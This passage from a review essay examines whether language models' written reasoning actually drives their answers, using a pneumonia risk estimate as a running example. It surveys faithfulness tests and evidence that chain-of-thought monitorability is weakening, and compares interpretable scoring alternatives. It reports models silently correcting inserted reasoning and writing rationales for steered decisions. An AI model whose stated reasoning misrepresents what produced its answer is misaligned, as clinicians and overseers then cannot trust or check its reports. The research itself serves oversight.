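Writing out the full chain of reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time in algebra, but less than 10% of the time in three sets of school science questions. On LogiQA, unusually, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. So if adding a reasoning field leaves accuracy unchanged, a developer cannot conclude that the reasoning has no effect on the model's answers.

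The results of two further edits were evidence against the critics' view. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with strings of dots of various lengths and found no gain in accuracy, much as Wei and colleagues had found a year earlier. They also had a model paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. So where the reasoning helped, the benefit seems to have come from its readable content rather than from extra computing time or a code hidden in the wording.

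Results on model size support this view. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after reasoning than a 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, where Lanham and colleagues could control the difficulty, reasoning affected the answer less when the model was larger or the problem was easier. They suggest choosing a less capable model when a faithful explanation matters. Hospitals may not welcome that advice, because they would have to give up some accuracy.

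Lanham and colleagues accept, as Xu and colleagues later did, that reasoning can be faithful without affecting the answer. They had no independent way to observe the model's internal process, so they could not check the written reasoning against it.

However, a later study of reasoning models, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), found that cutting off the last part of the thinking harmed performance less than replacing its final value with a wrong one, which the models often copied directly. A model may therefore be able to answer without the end of its reasoning but still follow it when it is there.

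Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, combined an edit of this kind with a check on whether the output hangs together. For each of 7,186 problems, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong conclusion. Han and colleagues inserted it at the start of a model's thinking and let the model continue. Call the ordinary output o and the output after the insertion o′. They count the model as faithful on a problem only if

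χ(o) = 1, χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1

Here χ stands for a consistent stance, and equals 1 if the reasoning, any explanation and the answer all support the same conclusion, or if a later part identifies what was wrong with an earlier one. κ stands for causal influence, and equals 1 if the inserted argument changed either the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its answer. Han and colleagues scored only cases in which the inserted argument contradicted the model's original reasoning, because if the two agreed, an unchanged answer would reveal little about the argument's influence.

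Twelve open reasoning models failed this standard in 49.7% of cases. The share of faithful outputs ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. Across tasks, the share was 24% for writing code, 28% for mathematics, 52% for questions about biomedical abstracts and 70% for legal decisions. Accuracy did not predict faithfulness after Han and colleagues adjusted for differences between models and tasks.

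Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion, with lack of influence a secondary cause, so this does not mean that half of all answers were fixed in advance. Often a model made a silent correction, giving an answer that departed from the flawed reasoning without comment. For the woman with pneumonia, the model would conclude in its reasoning that she is in little danger, then give a risk estimate of 0.32. A clinician should distrust that reasoning, but the estimate may be fine. The definition also counts an output as unfaithful when the model spots the flaw, says so and returns to its original conclusion. Because the conclusion is unchanged, κ equals 0, even though the model addressed the flawed argument.

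This may partly explain why mathematics did so badly here, although algebra had shown the strongest dependence on the text in 2023. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to repair a local error to finish a calculation, which makes silent corrections more likely. Reasoning models are probably also better at detecting a wrong sum than the older assistant was.

In *RFEval*, Han and colleagues compared versions of two model families that had learned from worked examples with versions that had then also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The share of faithful outputs fell from 60.1% to 46.3% in one family and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. Korbak and colleagues had valued this sort of training because it puts no direct pressure on how the thinking looks, but it evidently also puts little pressure on the thinking to agree with the answer.

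### Parallel computation, sequential text

Barez and colleagues (2025) generalize from such findings in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, arguing that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. It isn't sufficient because it can be fluent, and even correct, without showing what produced the answer. One reason they give is that a transformer processes many features at once, spread across its layers, whereas text presents one step after another. In the pneumonia case, the woman's age, blood pressure, lactate and nursing home might all push the estimate up together, with no internal step that corresponds to "low blood pressure suggests poor perfusion". A sequence of sentences would then be at best a partial account. Barez and colleagues don't want to abandon chains of thought, but they want causal tests before anyone treats one as an explanation.

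The algebra results show that written steps feed back into the model's computation, so the text is sometimes part of the process it describes. The view that the reasoning is written around an answer already reached is strongest when the model could have produced the answer without writing anything.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, spell out what a faithful chain of thought would have to do. With x for the prompt, r for the reasoning and y for the answer, they set three requirements:

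- Sufficiency: H(y | r) is low. Someone who saw only the reasoning would have little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: I(x; y | r) ≈ 0. Given the reasoning, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer.
- Necessity: changing r changes y.

A rationale that ends "so I estimate 32%" is sufficient, however the model reached that number. Completeness is much harder to achieve, because a hospital record may hold hundreds of facts, and a four-sentence rationale is incomplete if any fact it omits still affects the estimate. Almost every short clinical rationale will be incomplete to some extent, so it is more useful to ask whether the omitted facts matter to the reader.

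Jia and colleagues also compared two models on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. But when the researchers blocked each model's access to its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers shifted less. They regard this as a bias in that measure, and another measure, based on how sensitive the answer was to each token, ranked the models as expected. The result could also mean that a model can disclose its influences fairly well in reasoning that its answer hardly depends on.

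### Finding the answer before the reasoning

Several groups have looked for the answer inside the model before it writes a word. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of two-option question, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged them over the questions that the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and took the difference:

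w = μ_yes − μ_no

For each new question, they used a probe, which here measures how closely the activations point in the direction of w. The probe's score predicted the eventual answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every model when the task was to spot anachronisms or judge social behaviour. The AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 for sport and from only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma from 65.4% to 89.6%.

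So information that predicts the answer is often present before the reasoning, but this does not show that the model has already reached its answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that a probe tests whether a model represents some information, regardless of whether the model uses it. A probe may also detect the findings that go into an answer rather than the answer itself. A model that has just read the woman's record will have some internal trace of her blood pressure and lactate. Across many patients, a probe could use those traces to predict the model's final estimates quite well, even if the model combined the findings only while writing the rationale. An ordinary regression on the same laboratory values might also predict the estimates well, although the values themselves contain no decision.

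Cox and colleagues therefore also tried steering, adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model writes. This flipped the answer often, and more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. In one example the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and answered accordingly. In other cases it listed true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar results for reasoning models deciding whether to call an external tool. Steering flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain of thought often rationalised the new decision.

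Steering shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that the model reached the answer independently of the text. Cox and colleagues steered at every token of the reasoning, so the false claim about Messi may have led to the wrong answer. The cases with true premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow are better evidence for the critics, because there the model's answer contradicted the one its text supported. Steering also had little effect on the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried.

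A model can also change an answer it reached early. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with a misleading argument for the other answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions. The models had the right answer available on these questions, where the probe was nearly perfect and reasoning was needed least.

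This result should worry both supporters and critics of required reasoning. If a model could estimate the woman's risk well from the record alone, a rationale would add little, but one that misstates her lactate as 1.3 might still lower the estimate.

How early a model's final answer can be predicted depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer with a probe and also by interrupting the model and forcing it to answer. A second model read the text so far and reported whether the reasoning had reached a conclusion. On MMLU, which relies mainly on recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the second model could detect a conclusion in the text. Boppana and colleagues call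 this performative reasoning. On GPQA's harder, multi-step questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

They measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe and the reader improved as the text grew. A value near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model worked it out. The value for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged somewhat behind its internal answer even on hard questions. Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. Models backtracked or changed their minds almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift, which suggests that these moments reflected real changes in the model's internal state.

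A risk estimate for the woman with pneumonia is probably closer to the MMLU end of this range, and an estimate based on years of conflicting notes is probably closer to the GPQA end. On a hard case, though, a reasoning model would do most of its reasoning in the hidden thinking, before it starts the JSON rationale.

### Doing more without writing

The amount that models can work out without writing is growing. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, trace part of this growth to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity, which over N tokens is

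exp[−(1/N) Σ_t log p(w_t | w_<t)]

A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning, but expect monitoring to get harder as models improve.

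The LessWrong user draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and adds that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. Looped transformers pass each token through some of their layers several times, which loosens the limit on unwritten computation that Korbak and colleagues relied on. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

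Much of the improvement in each new generation of models comes from lower perplexity, so developers are unlikely to give it up to get more informative reasoning. If the pattern that Lanham and colleagues saw in 2023 still holds, models will be able to answer a growing share of clinical questions before they write anything, though what they then write may still change the answer.

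## The view that the number should be calculated from explicit reasons

Supporters of required reasoning hope that the rationale influences the risk estimate, and their critics doubt that it does. Other researchers would rather not leave this to the model. They want software or a clinician to calculate the estimate from stated reasons, using a fixed formula. In the notation used earlier, the model no longer draws the number from p(y | x, r). Instead,

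y = g(r)

where r is now a list of findings and g is a formula, which can be as simple as addition. The record x can affect y only through r. Sufficiency, completeness and necessity, the three requirements that Jia and colleagues set for faithful reasoning, then hold by design, as long as every finding on the list carries weight in the formula.

Hospitals have worked this way for decades. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) lists the rules of CURB-65, a pneumonia score. A patient gets one point each for new confusion, a blood urea nitrogen above 7 mmol/L, at least 30 breaths a minute, low blood pressure (systolic below 90 mmHg, or diastolic 60 or lower) and an age over 65. A score of 3 or more favours hospital treatment. The woman in the example gets a point for being 78 and none for her systolic pressure of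 94. The rules don't include lactate or the nursing home, so her doctor knows that neither affected the score and can decide separately how much they matter.

### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) set out the general argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. People often build a second, simpler model that imitates the black box and present it as an explanation. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the original could replace it. If the two models agree 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and the user doesn't know which ones.

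Even close agreement would not make the explanation faithful. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison. It uses age and criminal history, which correlate with race in her datasets, but it does not use race itself. An imitation that relied on race could reproduce many of the model's predictions, and a judge given it as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the model predicted an arrest because the person is black.

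The same network writes both the number and the rationale in the JSON field, so the rationale is not a second model, but part of the argument still applies. If the paragraph about the woman with pneumonia fully determined the 0.32, a developer could compute 0.32 from it without the model. Nobody can, because the paragraph leaves too much out. It ends by calling her risk moderate, which would fit 0.15 or 0.45 about as well as 0.32. Rudin makes a similar point about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network relied on. In one case, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same, so neither explained the label. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, groups written rationales with saliency maps and contrasts explanations that persuade with models whose structure shows how they work.

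Rudin argues, against the usual objection, that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones, particularly for structured data with meaningful variables. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to predict reoffending. A model with three if-then rules, based on age, sex and past offences, had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one.

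Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A developer of a JSON risk tool could meet this requirement with little extra work by publishing the results of a scoring chart or a logistic regression on the same patients.

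### Critics who would not require simple models

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) share much of Rudin's criticism but not her remedy. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to increase trust or transparency, or reduce bias, in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to reach those goals, and caution against requiring explainability. A well-validated model that returned only a risk estimate of 0.32 could satisfy them, but not Rudin. Validation measures how often such a model errs across many patients, so a doctor could not use it to discover that the model had missed something about a particular patient.

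In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) address the objection that users often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense, and so fall back on intuition. They argue that this applies mostly to images, where a highlighted region could mean many things. Entries in health records, such as body mass index or glucose, have clear meanings, so a clinician can judge whether it makes sense for a model to rely on them. Cinà and colleagues still advise using a simple, transparent model whenever possible.

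*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) objects that doctors rely on their colleagues' explanations, even though these often don't match how the colleagues reached their judgements. An approximate explanation can also help users predict how a model's output would change if the inputs changed, but with a scoring chart they can simply recalculate the score.

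Free text is a harder problem for Rudin's position. Much of what matters about a patient is in clinical notes, and a scoring chart has no box for a daughter's remark that her mother stopped eating on Tuesday. Rudin worked with free text in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the records included repair tickets and accounts of cables dating from the 1890s. Different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. The most accurate models were simple ones built from the variables this process produced. Free text therefore does not rule out a simple model, but the researchers had to work repeatedly to turn it into usable variables. Language models could greatly reduce that work. Of two methods from 2026, one uses a language model to weigh the facts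 about each patient, and the other uses one to propose the rules of a score.

### Adding up Shapley contributions

In *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026) ask a model for its estimate with and without each fact, convert the differences into contributions, and add them up to get a new probability. The contributions are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members.

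Suppose the model considers only two facts about the woman with pneumonia, her lactate and the nursing home, and gives these estimates, which are invented for illustration. The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p / (1 − p)]. Contributions can be added on this scale without pushing the resulting probability below 0 or above 1.

| Facts in the prompt | Model's estimate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.20 |
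| Lactate only | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Nursing home only | 0.15 | −1.73 |
| Both | 0.32 | −0.75 |

Adding the lactate first raises the log-odds by 0.81, from −2.20 to −1.39. Adding it after the nursing home raises them by 0.98, from −1.73 to −0.75. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.90. For the nursing home, the two increases are 0.46 and 0.63, which average 0.55. Adding both Shapley values to the starting point gives −2.20 + 0.90 + 0.55 = −0.75, which converts back to a risk of 0.32. The output now shows that the nursing home raised the estimate, which the original rationale left out.

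With m facts, the Shapley value of fact i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other facts, |S| is the number of facts in S, and f is the log-odds of the model's estimate. The factor in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. The reconstructed probability is

p = σ(φ_0 + φ_1 + … + φ_m)

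where φ_0 is the starting point and σ converts log-odds back into a probability.

In the two-fact example, the sum equals the model's own estimate. That always happens if the model gives one fixed answer for each set of facts and the calculation covers every set. In practice, the model's answers vary from run to run, and ten facts allow 1,024 sets. Nan and colleagues therefore sample a few sets for each fact. They also describe the patient with and without that fact in the same prompt, because models tend to compare cases more reliably than they estimate a single probability. The contributions explain only the reconstructed probability, which can differ from what the model would have answered directly.

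In tabular data, leaving a value blank or marking it "unknown" can make the model overestimate the risk, so Nan and colleagues fill the gaps with the values of a reference person. In the stroke data, this is a 40-year-old man without hypertension or heart disease. For one 82-year-old woman, the contributions to the log-odds relative to this man were 1.17 for age, 1.64 for hypertension, 0.66 for heart disease, 0.85 for smoking, −0.08 for sex and zero for the rest, for a total of 4.24. Adding this to a starting risk of 1%, or −4.60 in log-odds, gives a stroke probability of 0.41.

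That figure depends heavily on the starting risk. When Nan and colleagues asked the model for the reference man's risk, its answers averaged 0.1% rather than 1%. Starting from 0.1%, the same contributions would give the woman a probability of about 0.065. Changing the starting risk shifts every patient's log-odds equally, so it affects calibration but not AUROC. Nan and colleagues report good calibration on their tabular tasks when the starting risk is suitable, and suggest taking it from historical statistics or experts.

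They tested the method with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old, on four tabular datasets covering income, loan defaults, heart disease and stroke. Each test set had 300 people, half of whom had the outcome. The main baselines asked the model directly for a probability or a verbal level such as "likely", once or up to ten times. Other baselines gave the model worked examples, asked the question in positive and negative forms, or built a Bayesian network from the model's judgements. A further test predicted 30-day readmission from the discharge summaries of 200 patients, using eight factors such as overall health and the recent hospital course. The table gives the AUROC for the three medical tasks.

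| Task | Model | Best direct prompting | Shapley reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.807 | 0.816 |
| Heart disease | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.816 | 0.844 |
| Stroke | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.816 | 0.814 |
| Stroke | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.836 | 0.826 |
| Readmission, from notes | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.641 | 0.630 |
| Readmission, from notes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.672 | 0.659 |

Picking the best of several direct prompts slightly inflates direct prompting's score, and the standard errors for reconstruction on heart disease and stroke were 0.02 to 0.03, so the medical results show roughly equal performance. The gains were clearer for income and loans. On the discharge summaries, the AUROC of Nan and colleagues' method was lower with both models, although they describe the method as consistently better. Its AUPRC was higher with GPT-4.1-mini, at 0.645 against 0.627, and about the same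 with Gemini.

Parity would still be a good result if it came with a faithful explanation. This explanation is partly faithful, because anyone can add the contributions and confirm the 0.41. But each contribution comes from the model's own estimates for hypothetical patients, and how it reached those estimates is still hidden. In the stroke data, a glucose level of 117 added 0.98 for a 29-year-old woman, while a level of 224 added only 0.62 for a 68-year-old man with heart disease. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a fact's contribution depends on the other facts. A clinician would notice the oddity, which a paragraph of prose could easily have concealed, but the contributions don't explain it.

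The method is also slow. The stroke estimates took an average of 93 seconds per person, even with many comparisons in each prompt. Free text requires a separate prompt for each comparison, and a forecast of apple prices from an industry report took about 330 seconds.

### Checklists that data have tested

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues use language models only to build a score. The score is a checklist of at most six yes-or-no rules, each worth one point. Clinicians apply it without a model.

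A model first proposes rules in a restricted format. A rule can set a threshold, compare two measurements, look for a change over time, or join simple conditions with "and" or "or". The model is given descriptions of the variables and summary statistics, but no individual patient records. Ordinary software then tests each rule on patient data. It discards rules with an AUROC below 0.60 and rules that pick out nearly the same patients as one already in the pool. A second model rejects rules that make no clinical sense. A third assembles the remaining rules into a checklist and revises it as the software reports how well each version performs. The software keeps the best version and sets the cutoff score for high risk.

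One resulting checklist predicts death within three years for people with cystic fibrosis. It relies on FEV1, the volume of air a person can force out in one second, as a percentage of the normal value. A patient gets a point for each of these:

- a fall in FEV1 of at least 15% from the best of the past five years
- a current FEV1 of 50% or less
- a current FEV1 of 30% or less
- at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home

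Two points mean high risk, so a reader of the list can see that a patient with an FEV1 of 28% reaches the threshold on that measurement alone.

The main evaluation covered eight tasks using structured data from two large American databases of hospital records, MIMIC-IV and eICU. The tasks included predicting acute kidney injury, long hospital stays, the need for drugs to raise blood pressure, and death among patients with heart failure. When GPT-5 proposed the rules, the checklists had a mean AUROC of 0.71. Two established methods for learning point scores, FasterRisk and RiskSLIM, reached 0.68 and 0.66, and an earlier method for learning checklists reached 0.62. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues restricted the two point-score methods to weights of −1, 0 and 1 for comparability, so the comparison does not show them at their best. The new checklists, which a clinician can add up by hand, did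 slightly worse than less restricted models, with 0.73 for decision trees and 0.72 for logistic regression.

Testing the rules on real data mattered more than any other part of the process. When a language model wrote the score freely, without testing its rules, the mean AUROC fell to 0.59. The checklists also had higher AUROCs than established guidelines when Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested them on patients from elsewhere. They built one checklist, for deaths in intensive care, from one hospital's data and tested it at another, and they built the cystic fibrosis checklist from British patients' data and tested it on Canadian patients.

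A checklist score must be calibrated before it can be used as a probability. To evaluate the checklists, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues divided the number of satisfied rules by the total number of rules. A heart-failure patient who met one rule out of six would get 0.17, although only 5% of the patients in that dataset died. The scores can still be used to rank patients, and the share of patients with the outcome generally rose with the score. To get a calibrated risk, a hospital would have to replace each score with the outcome rate among patients with that score, preferably using its own patients' data.

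A reader can inspect every step from an individual patient's measurements to the score, which Shapley reconstruction does not allow. Only the model's choice of which rules to propose remains hidden. A reader may never learn why it suggested 30% rather than 35% for FEV1, but the software accepted the rule because of its performance, not the model's reasons for proposing it. However, the score will lack any useful rules that the model never proposes. Also, if a measurement is missing and the software cannot fill the gap reliably, the rule counts as not satisfied, so a patient whose lactate nobody measured can appear to be at lower risk than she is.

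### Errors before the addition

These checklists use variables that a hospital already stores in structured form. To apply one to free text, a person or a program must first extract those variables from the notes, and a language model is the obvious candidate. A developer could drop the probability field from the JSON, ask the model for a list of findings, and use a few lines of code to calculate the risk. If the model then copies the woman's lactate as 1.3 instead of 3.1, the code will calculate too low a risk, and the error won't be visible in the total.

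The Shapley method has this problem with free text too. A model chooses the factors and summarises what the document contains about each. In the apple-price forecasts, Nan and colleagues found that this step was "highly stochastic" and could greatly affect the estimate, so they repeated it ten times and averaged the results. Averaging reduces random variation but does not correct mistakes the model makes every time.

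A wrong lactate value is easy to catch by checking the laboratory record, which is harder to do for a judgement. Suppose the score adds a point for frailty and the model has to decide from the notes whether the woman is frail. If it classes her as frail because of the words "nursing home", those words raise her risk without appearing in the sum. The guarantee is therefore strongest when every input is something a person can look up in the record, such as a measurement, a date or a drug.

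## Whether the written reasoning drives the prediction

Researchers have two ways to test whether a rationale affects the risk estimate. They can change the rationale and keep the patient's record the same, or they can change the record and let the model write a new rationale. Most medical studies have changed the record, although changing the rationale is the only direct test.

### Changing the rationale and changing the patient

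A reasoning edit keeps the record x fixed and replaces the rationale r with another text, r′. The tester then compares p(y | x, r) with p(y | x, r′). For the woman with pneumonia, the tester could change "a lactate of 3.1" to "a lactate of 1.3" in the rationale, leave the laboratory result in the record unchanged, and have the model continue from the edited rationale. If the estimated risk reliably falls from 0.32 to 0.22, the edit caused the fall, because nothing else changed.

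A risk that stays at 0.32 is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the rationale, or it may have detected the conflict with the record and gone back to 3.1 without comment, as in the silent corrections that Han and colleagues observed. The edit may also have been too small to change the estimate.

A case edit changes the record to x′, and the model writes a new rationale and a new risk estimate. If the tester changes the lactate to 1.3 and the estimated risk falls, the lactate matters to the estimate. If the new rationale also drops the remark about poor perfusion, the rationale follows the record. But the lactate could have affected the estimate directly, through the rationale, or both. A case edit can therefore show whether a rationale names what matters to the estimate, but not whether writing the rationale affected the estimate.

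Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. Reasoning has "causal" faithfulness if the prediction depends on it, and "explanatory" faithfulness if it reflects what produced the prediction. Only causal faithfulness requires the reasoning to come before the prediction, so a developer can also test answer-first JSON by editing details of the case. Siegel and colleagues recommend measuring the two separately, partly because stronger models may solve more tasks without needing the text. Even a model that depends on its text might use words differently from the people reading them.

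### What a probability can reveal

Suppose a model writes a rationale for each of two patients before estimating their risk, giving patient A 0.40 and patient B 0.10. A tester then pairs A's record with B's rationale, and the model returns 0.34.

| Record | Rationale | Risk | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.40 | −0.405 |
| A | B | 0.34 | −0.663 |
| B | B | 0.10 | −2.197 |

Swapping the rationale had a small effect on the model's estimate. Changing both the record and the rationale lowers the log-odds by 1.792, while changing the rationale alone lowers them by 0.258, about 14% as much. Most of the difference between the two estimates therefore came directly from the record. Yes-or-No answers with a cut-off of 0.5 would have hidden the effect of the swap, because the model would have answered No all three times.

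Giving the model B's record with A's rationale, the opposite swap, would be a useful check. If the effects of record and rationale on the log-odds add up, this should raise B's log-odds by the same 0.258, for a risk of about 0.13. A different result would mean that the effect of a rationale depends on the record beside it. That is quite likely, because the model could discount a rationale that plainly belongs to another patient. For example, B's rationale might describe a normal lactate while A's record shows a high one. Swapping rationales between patients with similar findings but different estimates would reduce this problem.

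The tester also has to separate the effect from ordinary variation. Stated probabilities tend to fall on multiples of 10%, so a single run might well return 0.40 or 0.30 and miss a change to 0.34. If individual estimates vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of 25 runs has a standard error of 0.01, small enough to detect a change of 0.06. Replacing A's rationale with another that the model wrote for A would show how much the estimate changes when the content is roughly the same.

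A reasoning model's hidden thinking may already contain the estimate, so for a full test the tester must also be able to access and edit that thinking.

Siegel and colleagues also prefer to use probabilities when testing case edits. They started from an earlier test by Atanasova and colleagues, which inserts a word into a question and, if the predicted label changes, checks whether the new explanation mentions the word. Under that test, a shift from 49% to 51% counts as an effect because the label changes, while a shift from 1% to 49% does not. A model can also get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation, because the explanation then always includes the inserted word.

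Their alternative measures the size of each shift and correlates it with whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. For predictions P before the edit and Q after it, the shift is

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

which for a two-outcome risk is just the absolute change, here 0.40 − 0.34 = 0.06. A score of 1 means that explanations mention words exactly in proportion to their effect, and 0 means that mentions are unrelated to effect. Copying out the question no longer helps. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proves that if mentions are statistically independent of effects, the expected score approaches zero as the sample grows.

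The two scoring methods can disagree sharply. These are the results for Llama 2 70B, an old model, on three general language tasks.

| Task | Influential words omitted, prediction first | Correlation, prediction first | Correlation, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 29.3% | 0.411 | 0.304 |
| Common-sense multiple choice | 24.1% | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Which sentence defies common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 | 0.238 |

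The explanations for the multiple-choice task scored best of the three on omissions but worst on correlation, because they were wordy and mentioned nearly everything. A clinical rationale that lists every abnormal result would have the same flaw. Writing the explanation first raised the correlation on only one of the three tasks, so it did not reliably produce explanations that named the right influences.

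Absolute changes in probability can understate important differences in clinical risk. A rise from 0.01 to 0.05 and a rise from 0.48 to 0.52 are both changes of 0.04, but the first makes the event five times as likely and could easily cross a threshold for treatment. Siegel and colleagues chose their measure partly because it gives little weight to shifts between very small probabilities, which rarely change a label, but log-odds would suit rare outcomes better.

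No published study appears to have edited a clinical rationale and recorded how a numeric risk estimate changed. Jiang and colleagues reviewed ways to evaluate clinical reasoning and found only one clinical study that tested faithfulness by removing evidence, and it used multiple-choice questions. Their search was not exhaustive. Several more such studies exist, but they either use exam questions or edit the case rather than the rationale.

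### Blocking the paths inside the model

With an open-weight model, a tester can block a path instead of rewriting any text. A transformer draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and software can stop the answer's tokens from attending to the record or to the reasoning. Jia and colleagues built measures of completeness and necessity this way. In the notation used earlier, they are

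direct effect = D[p(y | x, r) ‖ p(y | r)]

necessity = D[p(y | x, r) ‖ p(y | x)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A large direct effect means that the record still adds something that the reasoning doesn't contain. A large necessity score means that the answer changes when the model can no longer use its reasoning.

These divergences depend on how certain the model is as well as on how much it uses the text. Suppose that blocking the reasoning moves a risk from 0.99 to 0.98. The divergence is about 0.003. For a move from 0.60 to 0.50 it is about 0.020, more than six times as large, although the log-odds change less. Jia and colleagues found a related problem in a model they had trained to repair code, where the direct effect rose and fell with the model's certainty. They therefore prefer a measure based on gradients,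 which describe how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each token. If g_t is that sensitivity for token t, the measure of necessity is

Σ_{t in r} g_t / Σ_t g_t

or the share of the total sensitivity that falls on the reasoning. It is only an approximation, since a small change in a token's internal representation is not the same as a rewritten sentence. A moderate risk estimate should suffer less from the certainty problem than an exam answer, unless the rationale ends in a verdict that makes the answer token nearly certain.

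### Editing structured fields

JSON often holds intermediate results in separate fields, such as a list of findings or a score for each criterion. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tested such structures outside medicine by editing them and checking whether the final answer changed to match. Models often produced structures that agreed with their answers but did not reliably revise the answer after an edit. They did so most reliably when grading student answers with a rubric that directly determined the grade.

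A risk score with fixed points is similar to that rubric, but a free-text rationale constrains the prediction much less. Even with the rubric, the strongest models did not always follow the edited version, which is a reason to let software calculate the score.

### An audit of fourteen models

Xu and colleagues ran the broadest medical test of both kinds of edit. They gave 14 models questions from four medical multiple-choice benchmarks and applied 30 different edits, producing about 364,000 answers. Seventeen edits changed the reasoning, for example by cutting it short, deleting a step, altering a number or reordering two steps. The other thirteen changed the question. Some removed a sentence or added an irrelevant one, and others changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding, or replaced a word for severity with its opposite.

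Their main result comes from the edits to age, sex, negation and severity, which they call destructive because these edits change clinical evidence. For 11 open-weight models, they recorded whether the new reasoning mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed.

| | Answer stayed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

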